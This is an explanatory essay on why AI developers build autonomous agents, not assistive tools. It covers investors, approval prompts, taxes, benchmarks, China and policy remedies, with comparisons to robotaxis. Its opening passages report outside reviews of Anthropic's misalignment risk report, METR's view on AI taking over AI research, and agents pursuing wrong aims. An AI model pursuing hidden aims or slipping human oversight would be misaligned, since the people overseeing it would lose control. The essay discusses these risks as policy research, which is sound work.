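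The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their own evidence was also limited. They described their review as relatively lightweight, based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and gave Anthropic the right to veto publication, though Anthropic removed nothing.

A car that drives better crashes less and gains no new way to hurt people. A more capable AI agent also makes fewer mistakes, but it can do more damage if it pursues the wrong aim or a criminal takes control of it. If limited ability is the main protection against that damage, each more capable model weakens it.

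The case that the risk is low may already be weakening. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the risk that AI takes over AI research. METR had much more access to Anthropic's data than before. It again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought that the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

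The *Risk Report* considers catastrophic harm more likely to come from Anthropic's own use of its models than from customers' use. That internal use is already large, with Claude leading 26% of AI development work by Anthropic's estimate (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, 2026). Investors who pushed Anthropic to sell assistive products instead of agents might therefore do little to reduce the worst risks, which come from agents it uses but never sells.

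### Could anyone measure an office agent as they measure a car?

Researchers can judge Waymo because driving is a narrow task, people have done it for billions of miles, and crashes are easy to count. A general office agent has much less of this:

| | Robotaxi | General office agent |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Driving on mapped roads | Whatever its tools and accounts allow |
| Human benchmark | Crashes per mile by drivers in the same places | Exists for some tasks, but few people record how often office workers make mistakes |
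| Harm | Crashes, which are usually obvious | Errors that may stay hidden for years |
| Amount of use | Waymo publishes its mileage | Companies rarely publish the number of tasks |

A company whose AI agent only handles refunds could measure the agent's error rate and compare it with that of human staff within weeks. It could send a random sample of requests to staff and have someone grade both sets of answers without knowing who wrote them. Companies that charge per result already count their results, but they have little reason to publish the failures.

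*Will AI Harm Us?* (Skorburg, 2026) contrasts Waymo, which started in a small part of suburban Phoenix with easy roads and predictable weather, with AI agents that companies release to everyone even though their reliability lags far behind their abilities. Skorburg thinks this unreliability also makes an AI takeover unlikely for now, and METR judges the risk low for a similar reason. An agent too unreliable to be trusted with a long task can't carry out a long and dangerous plan either.

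Even a good error rate would not capture the rarest harms, just as Waymo's record does not yet capture the risk of deaths. Agents could complete millions of ordinary tasks without showing how they would behave with access to a power company's control systems.

### Who is removing the approval steps?

Several developers have reduced the number of approvals, and their stated reasons mostly concern users. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that Anthropic added an automatic mode to Claude Code partly to reduce approval fatigue. According to the Singapore Consensus, Microsoft argued in a US government consultation that agents should refer only higher-impact or uncertain actions to a person. Given how people behaved in Yan's experiment, that could make agents safer if those actions are identified correctly.

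Staufer and colleagues report that ChatGPT's agent asks the user before sensitive steps such as paying, while Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity, works by itself once the user has given it a task. OpenAI and Perplexity both depend on outside investors, so investors alone can't explain the difference.

Companies that sell finished work and companies that charge by use both have commercial reasons to remove approval steps. But none of these studies links a missing approval step to those reasons or to an investor's request. There is much better evidence that users turn off approval prompts because they are tired of them.

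The evidence was stronger at Uber, which said it took the second person out of its test cars partly to run more of them. A record of an AI company weighing an approval step against the resulting loss of sales would be equally useful, especially if it showed who asked for the calculation.

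## What else pushes developers toward autonomy, and what would change it?

Investors can't be the only reason developers pursue autonomy. Google pays for its AI agents out of the profits of its other businesses, and OpenAI set out to build "highly autonomous systems" before it had any large investors. If managers, taxes or the habits of AI researchers also push developers toward autonomy, reforming venture funds would mostly change which companies sell autonomous products.

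### Managers, established companies and the pursuit of general AI

Acemoglu and colleagues, who imagined the two tools for aircraft mechanics, sort new technology into five types according to what it does to the value of people's skills:

| Type | Example | Effect on workers |
|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | An electric cable stripper replaces a manual one | Unclear: electricians do more, but prices may fall |
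| Capital-augmenting | A lighter, faster electric stripper | Unclear, for the same reason |
| Automating | A robot that installs cable | Existing skills lose value |
| Expertise-levelling | A fingertip sensor lets a medical technician measure blood oxygen without a lab | Newcomers gain, and established experts may lose |
| Task-creating | Fibre-optic networks | Electricians need new skills, and employers pay for them |

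They think companies build too much of the automating type and too little of the task-creating type. They admit that nobody has authoritative estimates and rely on "anecdotal evidence". The five types also describe what happens to jobs, not how much a machine does without approval, so a cable robot that asked an electrician before every cut would still count as automation.

Their explanation begins with managers and doesn't involve venture funds. Suppose a factory pays an experienced worker $100 a day because it depends on what she knows, although she could earn only $70 elsewhere. A machine could do her work for $90. If the owners buy it, they gain $10 a day and she loses $30, so together they are $20 worse off. Acemoglu and another economist, Pascual Restrepo, have found that firms do aim automation at work that pays people more than they could earn elsewhere. Managers in conflict with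 a union have another reason to automate, because a firm that needs its workers less can bargain harder.

This motive favours machines that make workers easy to replace, which need not be autonomous. One example is the imagined maintenance tool that tells an untrained person which screw to turn. Other machines manage workers, such as Amazon's Flex app, which hires, monitors and dismisses delivery drivers. Acemoglu and colleagues guess that the app's technology differs little from that of Empowerment Companion, an assistant that guides cleaners through their tasks at a social enterprise employing people with disabilities.

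They would counter managers' incentives by giving unions and other workers' groups more say over AI and by updating safety rules to limit untested AI at work. But workers' groups have their own interests. The American Medical Association has long opposed letting nurse practitioners do more of what doctors do, and a professional body with more influence over AI might oppose assistive tools for the same reason.

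Established AI companies also want to protect their business of selling automation software to large customers. Startups copy them in the hope of winning the same customers or being bought by one of these companies. Of the other pressures toward autonomy, this is the closest to the argument about investors, because venture funds need buyers for their startups. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that regulators examine acquisitions more strictly. That could backfire, because assistive startups need buyers too. Cursor's investors would not have wanted a rule that stopped SpaceX from buying it, and clean-energy investors did poorly partly because big energy companies acquired so few startups.

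Their last explanation is the field's devotion to artificial general intelligence (AGI). They offer no remedy for this because, they say, they are economists and not philosophers. They also note that a company expecting AGI within a few years would see little point in building assistive tools in the meantime. In February 2026 they doubted that AGI was close. If they are wrong about that, companies that skip assistive tools are acting on a sensible forecast, and their choice is not a market failure.

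### Tests that score machines working alone

AI researchers usually consider a task solved when a machine working alone beats a person at it. In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue that this habit steers developers toward replacing people. Most benchmarks, the tests used to measure AI performance, give no credit to a model for asking a good question, expressing doubt or helping its user learn.

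In a 2022 essay, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson called a broader version of this problem the Turing Trap, after Alan Turing's proposal to test whether a machine could pass for a person. Machines that imitate people compete with them, so workers lose the power to bargain for a share of the gains or for a different kind of machine. Brynjolfsson thought that technologists, managers and policymakers all had reasons to prefer imitation. He also thought imitation was a poor way to create wealth, since automating every job in ancient Greece would have given the Greeks effortless pottery but not modern medicine.

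Kulveit and colleagues would keep the cheap tests of machines working alone, and accept that a driverless car needs them. Developers would then try promising systems on simulated users, and those close to release on real people. They suggest starting with software, using real problems from open-source projects and four groups:

- people working alone
- AI working alone
- people and AI working together at the same time
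- people and AI working on the problem at different times

Researchers would record how many problems each group solved and how long it took. They would also check whether people accepted the right suggestions and whether they programmed better or worse without AI afterwards.

Testing real people is slow and expensive, and their skills vary. Simulated people are cheaper but, as Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge, probably show too little bias and fatigue. This is a serious problem for studying approval prompts, because fatigue is a large part of why people click through them.

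There is some evidence that the choice of score matters. Kulveit and colleagues cite research by Bansal and others, who found that the most accurate AI can make a worse teammate because people struggle to predict when a complex model will be wrong. Kulveit and colleagues give much less evidence that new benchmarks would change what companies sell. New benchmarks might even speed up the shift toward autonomy, since Vaccaro and colleagues found that combinations of people and AI do worse on average than the better of the two alone. Repeated results like these would give customers a reason to remove the person.

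### Taxes on people and machines

An employer who replaces a worker with software also stops paying the taxes on her wages. *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) estimates that the effective US tax rate on labour is 25.5% to 33.5%, while the rate on software and equipment was about 20% in 2000, 10% in the 2010s and 5% after the 2017 tax reform.

To see why this could matter, suppose that $30 of the $100 the employer spends on the worker goes to the government and that the $90 machine carries almost no tax. The employer still gains $10 by replacing her. If she stops working, the government loses $30, in addition to whatever she loses. If she moves to another job at the same pay, the government doesn't lose the $30, so the argument depends on some displaced workers not finding such jobs.

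In their model, the best tax rates would be about 18% on labour and 27% on capital. Moving to them would raise employment by 4% and shrink the range of automated tasks by about 4%. If Congress left existing taxes alone, the best policy in the model would be an extra tax of 10.15% on machines that do work in which people still have an advantage. Companies would then automate such a task only if doing so cut its cost by more than 10.15%, so the worker in the example would narrowly keep the job.

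Economists who commented on the paper in the same journal doubted that this would work. Lawrence Katz pointed out that tax officials can't easily tell which software replaces people, and that companies would relabel their purchases to avoid the tax. He also cited French research in which automation raised employment in industries that faced foreign competition. Eric Zwick objected to the model's assumption that the supply of capital responds only weakly to taxes, citing a study that found a response about ten times as strong. Robert Hall suggested that if the response were unlimited, the best tax on capital would be around 10%, the rate the United States charged in the 2010s.

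Zwick also described research, some of it his own, on earlier American tax breaks for equipment. Employment stayed the same or rose where companies used the tax breaks, although one study found that firms hired more skilled workers and employed fewer unskilled ones. Think tanks that favour lower taxes on investment go further. The Tax Foundation's *Increasing the Tax Burden on Automation Hurts Workers* argues that the model leaves out what shop staff can do once a machine takes over the checkout. ITIF (2020), a technology policy think tank, argues that higher taxes on machinery would slow wage growth.

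Congress has since moved further in the direction that Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo criticised. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025), a 2025 act cut the effective tax on corporate investment in equipment from 10.8% to 3.3%, and on off-the-shelf software from 20.2% to 1.8%. Research and development now has a rate of minus 47.2%, a large subsidy. These rates were calculated with a different method from the series that ends at 5%, so they don't continue it. Parks, of the Tax Foundation, defends immediate write-offs as a proven way to help businesses grow and hire.

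The change may not matter much. The Congressional Research Service expects the act to raise business investment by about 1.4%. Spending on training in firm-specific skills also has a tax rate of 1.8%, so companies have no tax reason to prefer software to training, though they still have one to prefer it to wages.

The tax code treats software the same whether or not it needs human approval to act. A law firm can deduct the cost of a copilot or an autopilot, and the autopilot saves more tax only if the firm then employs fewer lawyers. A fairer tax system might keep more people in work without making AI agents any safer.

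In 2018, South Korea introduced something close to a tax on automation by cutting the tax credit that large firms received for automation investments from 7% to 3%, according to ITIF (2026). This raised the after-credit price of a $100,000 robot from $93,000 to $97,000. Holtmann, Braun and colleagues, in *Investment effects of a quasi-robot tax*, found that automation investment fell sharply in industries where the cut affected many firms. That is a large response to a price rise of about 4%, though some firms may have rushed to buy robots before the credit shrank. The study is good evidence that taxes influence how many industrial robots companies install, but much weaker evidence about office software, which a company can buy by the month.

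### Perhaps nothing is distorted

Developers may be building autonomous systems because customers want them and the technology has become good enough. A company that needs its books closed doesn't particularly want a better accounting tool. Cheaper services also leave people with more money. An opinion piece in The Korea Times (2025) argues that savings from automation return as higher wages, higher profits and lower prices, which create jobs elsewhere, such as in personal training.

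History gives this view some support. Acemoglu and colleagues cite research finding that more than six in ten American workers in 2018 had specialties that didn't exist in 1940. Labour's share of national income rose for most of the twentieth century while factories automated. They attribute that rise to the creation of new tasks, which they doubt happens by itself. After 1980, new work appeared mainly in professional and managerial jobs, which often require a degree, while automation removed factory and clerical jobs.

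They also argue that assistance suits today's AI better, because an autonomous system has to be almost flawless, while a collaborator can be useful despite many faults. But a faulty assistant seems safe only where the person is still doing the job. A stethoscope helps a doctor and leaves them all of the diagnosing, whereas partial driving automation leaves the driver little to do and has shown no clear safety benefit.

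The more automation saves, the less taxes and managers' motives are likely to explain its adoption. Fin costs 99 cents per resolved query, while Sacra estimates that a person costs $10 or more. Abolishing all taxes on that person's labour might cut the cost by a third, to about $7, which is still far more than Fin. By contrast, Agility's humanoid robot costs a warehouse about as much per hour as a worker if it runs for two shifts, so a change in taxes could easily decide whether anyone buys it.

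Software agents that cost a tenth as much as people would spread under almost any tax system if they did the work equally well. The argument that taxes distort adoption is stronger for products that save customers only a little.

If investors neglect assistive products that customers would pay for, someone else should be able to make money by funding them. Acemoglu and colleagues expect the market to catch up eventually when the only problem is that good assistive tools don't exist yet. They have more reason to worry about managers who gain by weakening their workers, because competition between investors doesn't remove that gain.

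### Does China show that autonomy needs no American venture capital?

China has robotaxis and AI agents, and its government is far more involved in the AI industry than the American government is. In *Innovation Ecosystems Theory Revisited*, Arenal, Armuña and colleagues (2020) used expert interviews to describe how China's AI industry worked at the time. They put government at the centre, including regional and local government. In their account, cities competed for talent and capital, and both public and private venture funds supplied money.

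Chinese companies don't seem much less interested in autonomy than American ones, which suggests that American venture capital is not its main cause. Baidu runs a robotaxi service alongside its search business, much as Alphabet owns Waymo. Autonomy can attract money without Silicon Valley's funds, and perhaps without venture funds at all.

This is only a partial test, because Chinese developers have some access to American money and ideas. Pony.ai and WeRide sold shares in New York, and Chinese companies may pursue autonomy because their American rivals do. The Chinese government also has a reason to favour machines that do whole jobs. Arenal and colleagues note that China can no longer rely on a growing supply of labour and capital for economic growth. A government that wants more output from fewer workers could push developers toward autonomy, as could a venture fund that wants a huge market.

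China also produces assistive AI. In 2024, developers at a delivery platform there built a simple voice chatbot that makes phone calls for couriers with hearing impairments. Researchers cited by Acemoglu and colleagues found that it closed the gap between these couriers' customer reviews and those of other couriers. The platform profits when its couriers deliver well, so it had a reason to help them that didn't depend on outside investors.

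### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Problem it addresses | What has happened where someone tried it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax labour less and machines more | Taxes that favour machines | South Korean firms bought far fewer robots | Useful machines spread more slowly |
| Buy assistive AI for hospitals and schools | Too few customers for assistive tools | American hospitals and schools quickly adopted older technology | Officials may choose badly for everyone at once |
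| Grants and prizes | Research that aims to replace people | A prize race helped to start the driverless-car industry | Many funded projects fail |
| Make sellers pay for harm | Sellers who don't bear the cost of mistakes | Cruise's settlement cost it little compared with its spending | Sellers may try to shift the blame to users |
| Longer-lived funds | Venture funds' ten-year deadline | Alphabet, which has no deadline, kept funding Waymo | Higher fees and a longer wait for investors |
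| Permits that require safety evidence | Funders and managers in a hurry | California stopped Cruise's driverless service and kept Waymo off freeways | Small companies may run out of money |

**Public purchasing.** American governments could become very large customers for assistive AI. In 2023, government insurance programmes paid $2.1 trillion of the country's $4.9 trillion in health spending, and public money covers 92% of spending on schools. Acemoglu and colleagues want officials to use this spending power to buy AI that supports nurses and teachers, and they are helping to develop such a tool for teachers.

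They point to two precedents. After a 2009 law rewarded hospitals for adopting electronic health records and penalised them for failing to, adoption rose from about 10% to nearly all hospitals in under a decade. Schools have received internet subsidies since 1996, and by 2021, 95% of public school classrooms had Wi-Fi. Both figures measure installation, not whether patients or pupils benefited, and neither programme required anyone to decide how much a machine should do without a person.

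Employers that buy AI for their own staff may be the best market for tools that assist workers. Schneider Electric and the US patent office, for example, both built such tools without needing a $100 billion exit for investors. Schneider's assistant helps its engineers diagnose faulty equipment, and it reportedly halved the average time they took to complete a maintenance report. The patent office developed a search tool with the consultancy Accenture, and by June 2024 almost 80% of its examiners had used at least one such AI tool.

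**Grants and prizes.** The US government spent close to $3 billion a year on AI research between 2022 and 2024, which Acemoglu and colleagues think is enough to make a difference. Anthropic spends that much in about 16 days, so the money could not redirect the development of the most capable models. It could pay for many experiments on how people and AI work together, including the tests that Kulveit and colleagues propose.

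Companies might ignore research on human-computer interaction. Constantinides and Quercia report that AI patents cite only 13.4% of papers from the main conferences on the subject, compared with 25% in fields such as computer vision. Prizes give companies a more direct reason to build something. But the best-known example in AI, the driverless-vehicle races run by the US defence agency DARPA, rewarded autonomy. Kyle Vogt entered one as a student and later founded the driverless-car company Cruise. A prize for assisting people would need a goal as clear as reaching the finish line, such as the largest improvement in nurses' diagnoses.

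Liability rules that make sellers pay for the harm their products do would address the safety problem directly, whatever its cause. If a seller can avoid paying by showing that a person was nominally in charge, it has a reason to keep an approval prompt that nobody reads, or a driver who has nothing to do. A rule that held the seller responsible either way would reward whichever design caused less harm, so emergency braking and a well-tested robotaxi would both do well under it. But small companies might struggle to insure themselves, and a seller that fears a lawsuit may disclose even less about incidents than AI developers do now.

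A venture fund that lasted fifteen years instead of ten could wait for more testing, but it would cost more. On a $5 billion fund with a 2% annual fee, five extra years would add $500 million in fees, unless the fee fell over time. Limited partners would also wait longer to learn whether the fund's partners had invested well.

Longer funds would probably produce more autonomous machines, though more thoroughly tested ones, so critics who want less autonomy should be wary of this remedy. The ten-year deadline has mostly discouraged driverless cars, and Waymo exists because its owner could wait. Longer funds would also do little to weaken partners' incentive to back long shots, since their share of the profit would work the same way.

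**Permits.** A permit that requires safety evidence before launch could force a startup that is short of money to spend another year testing. In the earlier example, that year lowered the startup's chance of survival from 95% to 69%, because its money might run out. The requirement would protect the public but close about 26 more of every 100 such startups. The survivors would tend to be those with rich owners, such as Alphabet and Amazon.

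Regulators could reduce this cost by granting small permits first. A company might start with a few cars in an easy area and earn the right to expand by publishing its mileage and crashes. Investors would then have something to reward before the company had a full service. Starsky never managed to offer investors anything to reward at that stage. The approach also works after launch if regulators are willing to withdraw permits. California barred Waymo from its freeways before anyone had been hurt in a closed freeway lane, while Arizona suspended Uber's tests only after Elaine Herzberg had died.

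Office agents are much harder to license. An agency could ask for the error rate of an agent that only issues refunds, but a general agent has no single task to test. A permit for a general agent would probably have to limit what it can do, for example by barring it from permanently deleting files or moving money without a separate check.
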